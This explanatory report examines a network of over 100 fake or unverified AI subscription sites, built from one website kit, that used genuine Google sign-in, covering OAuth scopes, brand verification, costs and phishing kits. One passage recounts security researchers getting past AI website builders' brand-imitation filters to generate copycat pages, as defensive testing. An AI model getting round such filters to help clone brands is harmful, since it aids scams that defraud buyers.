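# Fake AI subscription sites that used a genuine Google sign-in (September 2026)

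## What did the researchers find?

In September 2026, the security company Malwarebytes reported finding more than 100 linked websites that sold subscriptions to AI tools and other online services. Some used the names of other companies' existing products, and others used brand names with no history that a buyer could check. Visitors logged in with a Google account through Google's real login page and then saw a list of paid plans. The danger was that people could pay for a product that was not what its name suggested, from a seller they had no good way to identify.

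Malwarebytes published the report on 21 September. Prices on the sites ranged from under $10 a month to more than $2,000 a year, according to Dasic (2026) in the report's Japanese edition, *安価なツールキットを使って2,000ドルのAIサブスクリプションを販売する偽サイト* (roughly, "Fake sites that use a cheap toolkit to sell $2,000 AI subscriptions"). The sites had the same underlying files, which came from a $249 commercial website kit, and their developers' email addresses were closely related. These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that a single operator or a closely connected group ran the whole network. The descriptions of how the sites worked cover only those that Malwarebytes examined, which may be fewer than the full hundred or more.

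Help Net Security, a computer security news site, covered the report a day later. *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) summarised the findings and quoted the researchers, but added no separate investigation of the sites. Nearly everything known about the network therefore comes from Malwarebytes. No later Malwarebytes report on the sites has come to light, and it is unclear whether Google, OpenAI or the other companies concerned have responded publicly.

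### Copied names and unfamiliar brands

Dasic lists four existing products whose names appeared on the sites, and a fifth that no longer exists:

- GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in September 2026
- DaVinci Resolve, a video editor
- PixAI, a generator of anime images
- OpenCut, another video editor
- Omegle, a chat service that closed in 2023

An imitation site uses the name of an existing product. The risk is that a visitor "could believe they were buying from the genuine provider", as the researchers put it in a passage that Markovic quotes. But because a genuine provider exists, a doubtful buyer has something to compare the site with.

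Unfamiliar brands are product names with no public history to check. VoicesCloning, whose page promised to copy a voice from a ten-second recording, appears to be one. A site using such a name isn't necessarily impersonating anyone. A small company in its first month would also have no reviews or reputation, so the lack of a history doesn't show that a product is fake. But without that history, buyers can't find out who is selling the product or whether it does what the page promises. Markovic reports that the sites usually gave no company name, business address or independently verifiable contact beyond an email address on their own domain.

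The Omegle site fits neither description well. The name is familiar, but the original service has closed, and only visitors who didn't know that could think it was still selling anything. The site offered text and video chat with strangers, so "AI subscriptions" is a slightly loose label for the network. The other sites were closer to the label, offering study apps, voice cloning, video editing and general AI assistants.

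### How OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra

The fake GPT-6 Astra site is the easiest to compare with the real service, because Malwarebytes recorded the site's prices and OpenAI publishes its own.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, eighteen days before the Malwarebytes report. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a staged release in which a limited set of organisations had access first and customers on the paid ChatGPT plans would follow over the coming days. Developers would get the model through OpenAI's API, which connects their own software to it, and through Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

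Individuals ordinarily got Astra through a ChatGPT subscription, which included it as one of the available models. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, and two higher plans, both called Pro, cost $100 and $200. OpenAI had introduced this two-tier Pro structure in April, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026). Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for software development, but not in the ordinary chat window. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* explains that chat access started with the $100 plan, and that the model was called GPT-6 Pro in chat.

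On 10 September OpenAI stopped new sign-ups and upgrades to its most expensive plan, which cost $200, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, quotes the company's head of product calling demand for Astra "unprecedented". The pause lasted until the end of the month. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, points out that new customers could spend at most $100 on an individual plan during the pause.

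Some people were looking for Astra in a chat window where it did not appear, and others wanted a plan that OpenAI had stopped selling. Both groups were potential customers for a seller of fake access, but it is conjecture that any of them ended up on the fake site for those reasons.

A third party can also offer Astra legitimately. Any developer with API access can build a product on the model and charge for it. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI's launch price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's terms do prohibit reselling access to a Pro subscription. So a site selling Astra is not fake just because OpenAI doesn't run it. Malwarebytes' complaint was that this site posed as the existing product.

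### A visit to the fake GPT-6 Astra site

A visitor saw a polished product page and the browser's padlock icon. The padlock means only that the browser encrypts data sent between the visitor and the site, so it doesn't guarantee who runs the site.

On the sites Malwarebytes examined, visitors could not use the controls on the landing page until they logged in. The buttons for signing in or getting started led to Google's login page. Google then showed a consent screen asking visitors to share their name, email address and profile picture with an application called "GPT-6 Astra". These sites did not request access to Gmail or to files in Google Drive.

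According to Dasic, the examined sites generally took visitors to a pricing page after login instead of to the tool, and offered no way to try the advertised product before paying. The fake GPT-6 Astra site had plans at $89, $169 and $249 a month.

Dasic concedes that many legitimate services also require payment before use, so a missing trial does not establish that a paying subscriber would have received nothing. But without a trial, the buyer had to decide whether to pay based only on the page.

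The table sets the fake site's prices beside OpenAI's individual plans as they stood on 21 September 2026.

| Plan | Price per month | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Open to new customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Limited use, in Work and Codex only | Yes |
| ChatGPT Pro, lower tier | $100 | Also in ordinary chat, 50 messages a week | Yes |
| ChatGPT Pro, upper tier | $200 | Also in ordinary chat, 200 messages a week | No |
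| Fake GPT-6 Astra site | $89, $169 or $249 | None that a visitor could try before paying | Yes |

The fake site's cheapest plan cost more than four times as much as ChatGPT Plus, which included some use of Astra. Its two more expensive plans cost more than anything OpenAI was selling to new individual customers that day, and a year on the top plan would have cost $2,988. OpenAI has since added a $500 plan, which Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* on 29 September, eight days after the Malwarebytes report.

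The prices were still believable. Heavy ChatGPT users were used to paying $100 or $200 a month for Pro, so $89 looked like a small discount on the lower plan, $169 fell between the two, and $249 was $49 more than the upper one. None of these prices would have seemed too good to be true. Buyers could have spotted the scam by comparing them with the $20 Plus plan, but only if they knew that Plus includes Astra. In the first weeks of September, that was not obvious even to people already paying for Plus.

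OpenAI bills Pro monthly and does not offer annual payment, according to the late-October version of its help page *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. A careful buyer could therefore also have noticed that a yearly Pro plan differed from OpenAI's own offer. However, the three prices recorded on the fake Astra site were monthly, so this would have helped only if the site also sold a yearly plan.

### Claims on the pages and requests for files

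Some of the pages had performance comparisons, star ratings and exact numbers of users. The largest figure Dasic mentions is more than 12 million students, on the page of a study tool called Astra AI, which was a different site from the fake GPT-6 Astra one. Another page showed well-known companies as customers, but Malwarebytes found no evidence that those companies were connected to it.

A site's owner can put any of these claims on a page. Honest start-ups use ratings, testimonials and customer logos as freely as dishonest ones, so these tell a buyer very little. The figure of 12 million is slightly different, because a product with that many users should have left traces elsewhere, in reviews, app stores or the press. Malwarebytes checked this too, and Dasic writes that there were no independent reviews or official product listings to compare with the sites' claims. That absence counts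 more against a service that advertises millions of users than against one that presents itself as new.

Several sites also had visitors upload documents, recordings or other files for the advertised tool to process. This is a normal request for such products, since cloning a voice requires a recording of it, but visitors to these sites could not tell who received their files. A subscription fee is a known sum that a buyer may be able to dispute. A contract or voice recording is harder to get back, and the uploader cannot confirm that a stranger has deleted it. Markovic adds that the sites requested files before visitors could try the product, so a visitor could have handed over a private file without having seen the tool work. This is a risk of the arrangement, not a finding that anyone misused the files.

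### No fake login pages and no malware

Markovic quotes the researchers as saying that the sites they examined "did not use fake password forms or push malware downloads". Malware is software that harms a computer or spies on its user. The lack of fake password forms is more surprising, because a website with a copied brand and a Google login looks at first like phishing.

Phishing means tricking people into giving passwords, codes or card details to an impostor. Usually the attacker copies a login page, the victim types a password into it, and the attacker can then use that password to get into the victim's account. A month after the report on the subscription sites, Malwarebytes described a scheme to steal YouTube creators' Google logins. It used a fake "creator portal" that showed creators their own videos and viewing figures (Dasic, 2026, *Fake Amazon Music x YouTube deal lures creators*).

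When visitors signed in on the subscription sites, their passwords went only to Google. The operators received each visitor's name, email address and profile picture, which are not enough to get into a Google account. Any money the operators made came from people who chose a plan and paid for it.

It is less clear whether the payment step counts as phishing. A buyer on an imitation site may believe they are paying OpenAI, and if the card number went to an impostor, that step would be phishing. The absence of fake password forms does not settle the question, because it concerns only the login. A site with an unfamiliar brand may not be impersonating anyone, in which case the complaint has to be about the product or about a seller who cannot be identified.

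Checking the address bar before typing a password, a common defence against phishing, gave visitors no warning. The sign-in page was at Google's own address, so someone who checked would have gone on to the price list.

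## What does a genuine Google sign-in prove?

A Google sign-in proves to a website that the visitor controls a particular Google account. The visitor learns much less about the website. Google handled the login on these sites, but as Markovic points out, that doesn't make the product behind it legitimate.

A genuine Google sign-in confirms the user's identity to the site, but it doesn't show that the site is legitimate. In the same way, a hotel can check a guest's passport without the guest learning anything about the hotel.

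### How the sign-in works

Google's login service combines two standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a user share data from an account held elsewhere without giving the receiving site the password. It deals with permission, such as whether an application may read someone's calendar, but has no standard way to establish who that person is. OpenID Connect adds a standard way to identify the user. *OpenID Connect 1.0 draft-01* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) calls it "a simple identity layer" on top of OAuth. OpenID Connect's central addition is the ID token, a small signed record of who has logged in.

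Google's *OpenID Connect*, a guide for developers, sets out the sequence for a site with its own server:

1. Before any visitor arrives, the developer registers the application with Google. Google issues a client ID, which identifies the application, and a client secret, which works like the application's own password. The developer also lists the web addresses to which Google may send visitors back.
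2. A visitor clicks the sign-in button, and the site sends the browser to Google. The request contains the client ID, a return address, a random string and a list of scopes. Each scope is one category of data or access.
3. Google authenticates the visitor with a password, a passkey or another method that the account uses.
4. Google shows the consent screen, which names the requesting application and lists the data it wants. Consent is necessary only for data or access that the user has not already approved, so a returning visitor may not see this screen again.
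5. Once the visitor agrees, Google sends the browser back to the return address with a one-time code. The site checks that the random string has come back unchanged, which guards against forged login attempts.
6. The site's server contacts Google directly and exchanges the code and its client secret for two tokens. The ID token identifies the visitor. The access token lets the site fetch whatever data the visitor approved.
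7. The site looks for the visitor in its own database, and then either logs them in or creates a new account.

Much of this system protects the visitor from outsiders. Google requires the return address to match a registered one exactly, including capital letters and any final slash, according to its technical reference. When someone logs in to an honest site, a criminal therefore can't divert the login by changing the return address. But the seller behind an imitation site registered the application, so the exchange works as designed.

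The visitor's password is safe only if the login page really is Google's. In one scam from June 2026, the "Google" window was a picture inside the scammers' own page, according to Malwarebytes' *These convincing copyright notices are designed to steal Google logins* (2026).

### What the site receives

The subscription sites requested the user's name, email address and profile picture, which correspond to three standard scopes: `openid`, `email` and `profile`. The table shows what an ID token can contain when a site requests all three scopes.

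| Field | Content | When Google includes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sub` | A permanent identifier for the Google account, which Google never reuses | Always |
| `iss` and `aud` | Google as the issuer, and the client ID of the application receiving the token | Always |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times at which the token was issued and expires | Always |
| `email` | The user's email address | With the `email` scope |
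| `email_verified` | Whether the address has passed verification | With the `email` scope |
| `name`, `given_name`, `family_name` | The name on the account | Usually, with the `profile` scope |
| `picture` | The web address of the profile picture | Usually, with the `profile` scope |
| `hd` | The web domain of the user's organisation | Only for accounts that belong to an organisation |

Someone who signs in with a work account can reveal their employer's domain as well as their name.

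These scopes don't let the site read Gmail, open files in Google Drive or look at a calendar, because each of those needs a further scope that the consent screen would list. The access token works only for the scopes that the visitor approved, so here it gives access only to the same basic profile. A site can also request a refresh token, which lets it keep that access while the visitor is away but doesn't add to it.

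In the example in Google's guide, the ID token expires 65 minutes after Google issues it, but the information in it remains usable. Even if a user later withdraws the site's access to the account, the operator may already have copied the name and email address.

According to the standard, quoted in *What does the email_verified claim indicate in Google ID Tokens?* (2021), the `email_verified` field means that the login provider took steps to check that the user controlled the address at the time. The operator of a fake AI site could therefore use those details to build a list of working addresses, with names, of people interested in a particular product. Such a list would be useful for sending more scams, but it is unknown whether the operators used it that way.

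### What each side can conclude

The site can conclude from a genuine Google sign-in that somebody has just logged in to a particular Google account. Google signs the ID token, and the site receives it over a direct connection to Google. The token's `aud` field confirms that Google made it for this application.

The token from a genuine Google sign-in proves that the user controls a Google account, which is all that most websites need. It doesn't prove who the user is, because people can enter any name when they open an account, and a thief with a stolen password could log in too.

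The visitor receives no equivalent token about the site. A careful visitor can conclude from the address bar and the consent screen that the password stays with Google, that the site gets only the listed data, and that somebody registered an application. None of this shows who the seller is, whether the product exists, or what a subscriber would get for $249 a month. The sign-in also doesn't protect the payment, which is a separate transaction.

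Markovic nevertheless thinks the sites are convincing because of the genuine sign-in screen. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because visitors have often seen the same button on reputable sites.

### How Google's checks depend on the data requested

Google does review applications, and the reviews become more demanding as the requested data becomes more sensitive. It divides scopes into three classes.

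Non-sensitive scopes include the basic ones for signing in. Sensitive scopes cover actions such as reading Google Calendar events, adding a contact or deleting a YouTube video. According to Google's *Sensitive scope verification*, a developer who wants a sensitive scope must explain in writing why the application needs it and why a narrower one would not be enough, and must record a video showing the consent process and how the application uses the data. The review can take up to ten days.

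Restricted scopes give wide access to a user's data. Nango, a company that helps developers connect their products to other services, classes most Gmail and Drive scopes as restricted, including permission to read email. Google's *Verification requirements* limits sensitive and restricted scopes to certain types of application. Google's *Restricted scope verification* also requires a security assessment for any application that stores or transmits restricted data on servers, and Google's *Security Assessment* describes this assessment as annual.

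| Class of scope | Examples | Google's review | If the application hasn't passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensitive | Name, email address, profile picture | Brand verification, if the developer wants to show a name or logo | The consent screen shows the site's domain instead |
| Sensitive | Reading calendar events, adding a contact | Brand verification, a written justification and a video | A warning screen, and a limit of 100 new users |
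| Restricted | Reading Gmail, most access to Drive | The same, plus a security assessment if servers handle the data | A warning screen, and a limit of 100 new users |

A visitor would be most likely to notice the warning in the last column, which appears before the consent screen and describes the application as unverified. But according to Google's *Unverified apps*, both the warning and the limit of 100 users apply to applications that request sensitive or restricted scopes. An application that requests only a name, an email address and a picture triggers neither. In *Google OAuth external application in production needs verification, but login still works* (2022), a developer asked about a similar case, in which users were still logging in without any warning even though Google had marked the application as needing verification.

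So the subscription sites could sign up any number of visitors without facing the more demanding reviews. An honest shop would request the same three items, and Google tells developers to ask for no more access than they need, so the small request shouldn't be treated as a trick. A seller who wants card payments and has no interest in anyone's email can avoid the reviews without trying to, because they exist to protect the data in people's Google accounts.

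### What brand verification checks

For a site that requests only basic scopes, the one review that still matters is brand verification, Google's check of the name, logo and web domain that an application presents on the consent screen. Without it, users see only the application's domain, according to Google's *Manage OAuth App Branding*.

The developer first proves ownership of the domain through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. The application also needs a public home page on that domain that identifies the brand and describes what the product does; a login page alone is not enough. The home page must link to a privacy policy on the same domain, and the policy must explain how the application uses Google data.

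The developer then clicks a button to start an automated review, which typically takes a few minutes, according to Google's *Submit for brand verification*. If the automated system can't reach a result, a manual review follows and usually takes two or three business days. Google may email the developer afterwards to ask for more information.

These steps can show that the applicant controls a domain and has put a matching website on it. The published requirements do not include a company registration, an identity document or proof of a right to the name. Anyone can register an unused domain for a small fee, and a website kit helps to produce a polished home page with a privacy policy.

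Passing the review means little for an unfamiliar brand, because a seller can meet the requirement by inventing a name and using it consistently, whether or not the product works. An imitation site should have more trouble passing, because Google also forbids names that people may confuse with its own brands or those of other organisations.

### How did "GPT-6 Astra" get onto the consent screen?

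Dasic includes a screenshot of a Google consent screen and describes "GPT-6 Astra" in the caption as the application requesting the visitor's details. This is puzzling because, under Google's published rules, an unverified application should have shown only its domain, and a verified one should not have been able to use the name of an OpenAI model.

The application may have passed brand verification anyway. Complaints from other developers give some idea of what the review tests. In *Brand verification*, an August 2026 thread on a Google developer forum, the developer of an application called Pairwave reported four rejections. After the fourth, the only remaining objection was that the name on the consent screen did not match the name on the home page. In *App Name verification failures on required publishing*, another developer reported the same objection to an application for purely personal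 use and described trying "all sorts of different names".

A comparison of this kind catches inconsistencies, so an imitation that uses the same name throughout would pass. For example, if a site's home page says "GPT-6 Astra" and the developer enters "GPT-6 Astra" as the application's name, the two match. To enforce the rule about other organisations' brands, Google would also need a way to recognise them, such as a list of protected names or a knowledgeable reviewer. Google's help pages don't explain how the automated review enforces this rule. All seven examples of unacceptable names in *Manage OAuth App Branding* involve Google's own brands, such as "Gmail for Android".

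The model's name was also very new, so a list of known brands might not have included it yet. But a review that looked for well-known AI brands should have caught "GPT", which had been associated with OpenAI for years.

Another possibility is that Google sometimes displays names it has not verified. The Pairwave developer found a case of this by changing only the application's return address. The consent screen showed "Pairwave" when the address was on the developer's own computer, but showed the site's domain, willowyrd.com, when the address was on the live website.

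Google's rule has at least one exception, but it would not have helped the fake Astra site, because a return address of that kind sends visitors back to their own computers instead of to the seller. On the live website, Google applied the rule as written just the month before Malwarebytes published its report. However, the test covered only one application, and there may be other exceptions. On another help page, Google is less definite about the rule, writing that an application "may be subject to verification" before its name appears.

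The application probably wasn't in testing mode, which developers use before a public launch. Google limits testing to 100 users whom the developer has listed in advance, and a site selling to strangers can't list its customers before they arrive. A Malwarebytes researcher presumably wouldn't have been on the list either.

If an operator gets a harmless name approved and then changes it, Google saves the new name as a draft and keeps showing the public the approved one until the operator publishes a verified replacement. "GPT-6 Astra" would therefore still have needed to pass the review, unless the operator found a flaw in this process.

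The simplest explanation is that the caption is slightly imprecise. On the Pairwave developer's live site, the line labelled "App name" contained the domain. If the fake site's domain included the words "GPT-6 Astra" in some form, the caption writer could easily have given the product's name instead. Malwarebytes advises people to compare the application name on the consent screen with the brand on the site, which suggests that its researchers saw brand names on at least some of these screens. But this general advice would make sense even if some screens showed only a domain.

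If the caption is literally accurate, the application most likely passed brand verification. The Pairwave test suggests that a live site had to pass verification before its chosen name appeared, and an imitation site could satisfy the checks that developers have described. But this evidence is indirect, and the caption could be imprecise. Google could settle the question by disclosing whether it had verified the application.

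How much blame Google deserves depends on what the sign-in screen showed. If the application passed Google's review, Google approved a name that its own rules prohibit, and visitors saw that name on a genuine Google page. If the screen showed only a domain, the rule worked, and visitors had a clue that they were not dealing with OpenAI.

### What does a free email address indicate?

The consent screen also shows a contact email address for the application's developer. On several of the sites Malwarebytes examined, this was a free webmail address with no connection to the brand, according to Markovic. It is not clear whether the fake GPT-6 Astra site was one of them.

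Google calls this address the "user support email". Google's settings also have a separate field, "developer contact information", which Google uses to send notices to the developer. Visitors can see the support email, but according to Google's description of the screen, it appears only after they select the application's name. A visitor who goes straight to the continue button may never see it.

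Malwarebytes described a free email address as "not proof of wrongdoing", and many developers may use one because of how Google's settings work. The developer has to choose either the address of the Google account they are logged in with or that of a Google Group they manage. For someone working alone with an ordinary Gmail account, the Gmail address is the easiest choice. Plenty of honest developers won't bother to use an address on the product's own domain, because they would have to pay for a business account or register that address as a separate Google account.

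A free address should worry a buyer more when the seller claims to be a large company than when the seller claims to be a one-person project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that three-quarters of deceptive sites use a free address. If half of honest one-person projects also use one, seeing a free address multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.5. If the seller claims millions of users, and only one in a hundred genuine companies of that size would use a free address, seeing one multiplies the odds by 75.

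A business-like email address is not much reassurance, because it is easy to set up. Markovic reports that the sites' own pages usually gave an email address on the site's domain, so the operators could create such addresses when they wanted to.

An impostor can copy a product's name and logo onto the consent screen, but can't select OpenAI's support address as the developer contact without access to an OpenAI account or group. A free webmail address under the name "GPT-6 Astra" would therefore be a strong sign that the application was not OpenAI's. It would not show that the seller was a fraud, because an independent developer can legitimately build a product on the model and may well use Gmail.

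## How does a $249 kit become more than 100 sites?

The sites in the network advertised different products but all ran on the same starter kit, which is ready-made website code with the parts that most paid online services need. The buyer adds a brand and a product. Once the first site works, another needs little more than a new name, design and web address. The code, designs and addresses for 100 sites would cost roughly $1,650, which is less than one subscriber would pay for a year on the network's most expensive plan.

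### What the kit contains

Dasic describes the kit as a legitimate product for launching online services quickly. It costs a one-time $249, and extra templates, presumably alternative page designs, cost about $2 each. Neither Dasic nor Markovic names the kit, which spares its honest customers from suspicion but prevents outsiders from reading the licence or finding out how many ordinary businesses use the same code.

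The kit has four main parts:

- The account system creates a record for each user and keeps them logged in. On these sites, it would have taken over after the Google sign-in.
- The billing tools show the plans, take payments and record which plan each user has bought. On the network's sites they also showed a payment history and usage credits, which are prepaid units that a customer spends on each task.
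- The file storage holds whatever users upload, whether or not any tool goes on to process it.
- The admin controls let the owner manage the site without editing its code.

Buying a kit like this is not suspicious. Account and billing code is tedious to write and easy to get wrong, so a small software company may reasonably buy it and spend its time on the product.

Besides a brand and a product, the buyer needs a domain, hosting, a way to take card payments, and an application registered with Google for the sign-in. A real AI tool also needs a model, which its seller either owns or pays to use.

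The kit's seller advertises that customers can launch a product within an hour. That is realistic only for the website around the product, since a working video editor takes longer to build. A dishonest customer could skip building the product, so the kit would save them more time than it would save an honest one. It is unknown whether the network's operators skipped that work.

The speed does help to explain how a fake GPT-6 Astra site could appear within eighteen days of the model's release.

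### What the operators forgot to remove

The services seemed unrelated and had different colours, fonts and product names, but their payment pages and account settings were identical because they were built from the same kit.

Several sites also still had demonstration material from the kit. Dasic lists the kit's own brand name, promotional banners, generic menu items, and testimonials from people and companies clearly unrelated to the advertised service. Kit sellers include this material to show what a finished page could look like, and they expect customers to replace it. One site presented the kit's demo list of companies as its own customers. Another still had the word "boilerplate", which programmers use for reusable starter code, in the name of a paid plan.

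These leftovers suggest that some of the false claims were careless rather than invented. If a list of customers came with the demo page, the operator may never have chosen the names on it, though the list still misleads visitors. Similarly, an operator who charges for a "boilerplate" plan has not checked the price list carefully. Honest beginners make the same mistakes, so a leftover banner is better evidence of haste than of fraud.

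The kit made the sites cheap to copy, but the shared code also made them easier to link to one another. An operator who rewrote the code for every site would have been harder to trace but would have lost most of the saving. But other customers of the kit would have many of the same files, so the files alone do not identify a site's owner.

### What 100 sites would cost

The kit's prices allow a rough estimate, assuming the operator bought the kit once, used a different template for each site, and paid $12 a year for each domain.

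| Item | Quantity | Price each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starter kit | 1 | $249 | $249 |
| Extra templates | 99 | $2 | $198 |
| Domains, for one year | 100 | $12 | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,647** |

The $12 domain price is an assumption based on the cost of a .com address. VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, charged domain sellers $10.26 a year for each name when Malwarebytes published its report, and raised the price to $10.97 on 1 November, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). Sellers also pay a $0.20 fee to ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and then add a markup (*.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026*, 2026). This makes $12 a plausible but fairly low retail price. Other domain endings and introductory offers could raise or lower it.

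Each site after the first costs $14. For more than 100 sites, domains make up almost three-quarters of the total cost, so the price of the kit hardly matters.

A single $2,000 annual plan would cover the full $1,647. So would 19 monthly payments for the cheapest plan on the fake GPT-6 Astra site, at $89 each, or seven for its top plan, at $249 each. The kit also costs $249, but the operator pays for it only once. At the bottom of the network's price range, under $10 a month, it would take at least 165 payments.

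One $89 payment also covers the template and domain for six more sites. An operator could therefore try many names and still make a profit even if most of them attracted nobody. Dasic suggests that the network may have grown so large because each extra site cost so little.

The estimate leaves out hosting, advertising, payment fees, refunds, the operator's time and, if any of the products worked, the cost of running an AI model. Advertising could easily be the largest of these, because a new site has no visitors. Suppose an advertisement costs $1 per click and one visitor in 200 buys a plan. Each customer then costs $200 to find, and an $89 monthly plan doesn't recover that until the third month. An operator who found visitors for free would do much better.

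It is also unclear whether the licence allows the operator to use one kit on many sites. If the operator had bought a separate kit for each site, the total would rise to $26,298, and the operator would need to sell 14 annual plans at $2,000 to recover it. An operator who ignored the licence could presumably copy the code.

The calculation shows that the network was cheap to build. Actual sales are unknown, so it's unclear whether anyone made a profit from it.

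### AI website builders

A scammer who doesn't want to buy a kit can use an AI website builder, which generates a site from a written description. Some builders can also recreate an existing page from a screenshot or a web address.

In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) tested several builders for the security company Gen Digital. Using only free versions, they made pages resembling TikTok, Coinbase and Binance with almost no effort. Paid plans on these builders cost from $0.50 to $500 a month. The test pages were only designs. A working scam also needs a way to collect passwords or payments, and builders commonly reserve those functions for paying customers. The starter kit already includes accounts and billing.

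That difference is shrinking, because scammers do add payments to AI-built sites. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of Malwarebytes' own website made with v0, Vercel's website builder. The copy took payments through PayPal and hid the merchant's name on the confirmation screens, so buyers could not see whom they were paying.

Builders vary in how much they check. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that published sites without verifying an email address or phone number. Many builders have filters meant to refuse requests to imitate known brands, but these are inconsistent, according to Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*. Netcraft, a company that detects and removes phishing sites, easily got past the filters and generated working copies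 of a postal service's page and a streaming service's page, which it never published.

By August 2025, Netcraft had identified close to 100,000 domains that imitated 194 brands in 68 countries, according to PYMNTS's *Scammers Employ AI to Build Fake Versions of Real Websites*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 20 August. Netcraft estimated that these sites accounted for 6% to 7% of all online phishing.

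PYMNTS does not explain how Netcraft made the count, and it is unclear exactly what the number covers. McCarty Carino (2026) later described the total as 100,000 "AI-generated websites". PYMNTS reported that scammers created the domains with the help of "illicit AI tools", which could include the AI features of criminal phishing kits as well as ordinary website builders.

AI-built sites are also hard to recognise. Luke Wood of Netcraft said identifying them "is not an exact science". A common clue is a free web address on the builder's domain, but a site with a separate domain can look like any other. Some sites contain leftover text from the AI, occasionally including its warnings about phishing. A count based on such clues would miss the more careful scammers.

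Gen Digital's figure is similar to Netcraft's. Rubín and colleagues reported that the company had blocked about 140,000 malicious AI-generated sites between January and August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. This figure doesn't confirm Netcraft's, because the two companies may have counted different things, and their counts may overlap heavily. Several of the addresses Gen Digital published were on Webflow and Squarespace domains, where people also build pages by hand, so such an address doesn't prove that AI made the page. Both figures are best read as rough indications of scale.

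The 2025 totals are probably out of date as well. One builder that Netcraft tracks received fewer than 250 abuse reports in January 2025 and more than 4,000 a month by October. Another went from about ten attacks a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Some of that growth may reflect more people using the builders or reporting abuse, but it is too steep to assume that the totals still hold.

Unlike a lawful starter kit, a builder can copy a particular company's page and write the text for it, often for free. Someone could also easily combine the two by running the kit's billing system behind AI-written pages. It is not known whether the network's operators did this.

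### Phishing kits sold to criminals

Phishing kits are designed for crime. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026), published in October, describes BlueKit, a service that first appeared on a cybercrime forum in April. Customers run their phishing campaigns from a single dashboard. By September, the service had 176 variants of imitation pages for 97 brands, including Amazon, Apple and Google.

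BlueKit had grown quickly. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) reported that the kit advertised just over 40 templates in April and had a feature that bought and registered domains automatically. Netcraft's *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service* later confirmed that criminals were using the kit against real targets, and reported about 70 web addresses running it in a single week.

One of BlueKit's templates imitates ChatGPT, according to the security company CloudSEK. A phishing page like this would steal a customer's existing ChatGPT account. The fake GPT-6 Astra site also used OpenAI's brand, but tried to sell a new subscription.

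The starter kit has nothing like BlueKit's main functions. BlueKit captures passwords and logged-in sessions, which can let a criminal into an account even when it has two-factor authentication. It also screens visitors to keep automated security scanners off its pages and can send scam text messages in bulk.

| | Starter kit | AI website builder | BlueKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Launching a paid online service | Generating a website from a description | Taking over other people's accounts |
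| Price | $249 once, plus about $2 per extra template | Free, or up to $500 a month | Rental for 7, 14 or 30 days |
| Imitating a brand | The buyer supplies the name and text | The AI can copy a page | Ready-made pages for 97 brands |
| Taking subscriptions | Built in | Possible with extra work or a paid plan | Not its purpose |
| Stealing logins | No | Only if the user adds it | Built in |

EvilTokens, another phishing service, charged more than the $249 kit, between $600 and $1,500, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, reported on 22 September that Microsoft and Coinbase had taken the service down.

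Phishing services can support far larger operations than the subscription network. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had linked two such services, Lighthouse and Lucid, to more than 17,500 phishing domains targeting 316 brands. But those services rent their software to many criminals, whereas one operator may run all the subscription sites.

Netcraft points out that renting a phishing kit creates a payment trail that police can follow. BlueKit's operators try to limit this by accepting only cryptocurrency. The starter kit's seller runs an ordinary business and may well have the buyer's name, email address and card details, although these could be false.

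A lawful kit still has a large advantage for someone who wants to sell doubtful subscriptions. BlueKit's customers have to hide their pages from automated scanners because a copied login page reveals the crime. The subscription sites could stay visible to scanners, which would find only a product page, a genuine Google login and a list of prices.

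## Are the sites fraudulent, and does one operator run them?

The imitation sites misled visitors about who was selling by presenting themselves as other companies' products. Published evidence shows that buyers could not identify the sellers behind the unfamiliar brands, but it does not prove that those brands were fraudulent. One operator or team probably ran much of the network, but the main evidence is that the developers' email addresses were closely related.

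Whether the sites are fraudulent and whether one operator runs them are separate questions, because proving one would not prove the other.

### "Fake" sites and "unverified" subscriptions

Dasic's headline calls the sites fake, and Markovic's begins with "Scammers". Both articles are more careful further down, distinguishing the imitation sites from the unfamiliar brands. Markovic quotes the researchers, who say only that with the unfamiliar brands it is "difficult to establish who is selling the subscription". Markovic also calls the subscriptions "unverified", which fits the evidence better than "fake".

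The captions in Dasic's article make the same distinction. They label four of the seven sites in a gallery as fake: those using the names PixAI, GPT-6 Astra, DaVinci Resolve and OpenCut. The captions for Astra AI, VoicesCloning and the Omegle site only describe what each page offered or claimed. Malwarebytes used AI to translate this edition into Japanese, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but the English quotations make the same distinction.

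A one-line description of Markovic's article nevertheless refers to "over 100 fake AI subscription sites". It is unknown how many of these were imitations. Several sites may have copied the same product, and neither article may mention every copied name.

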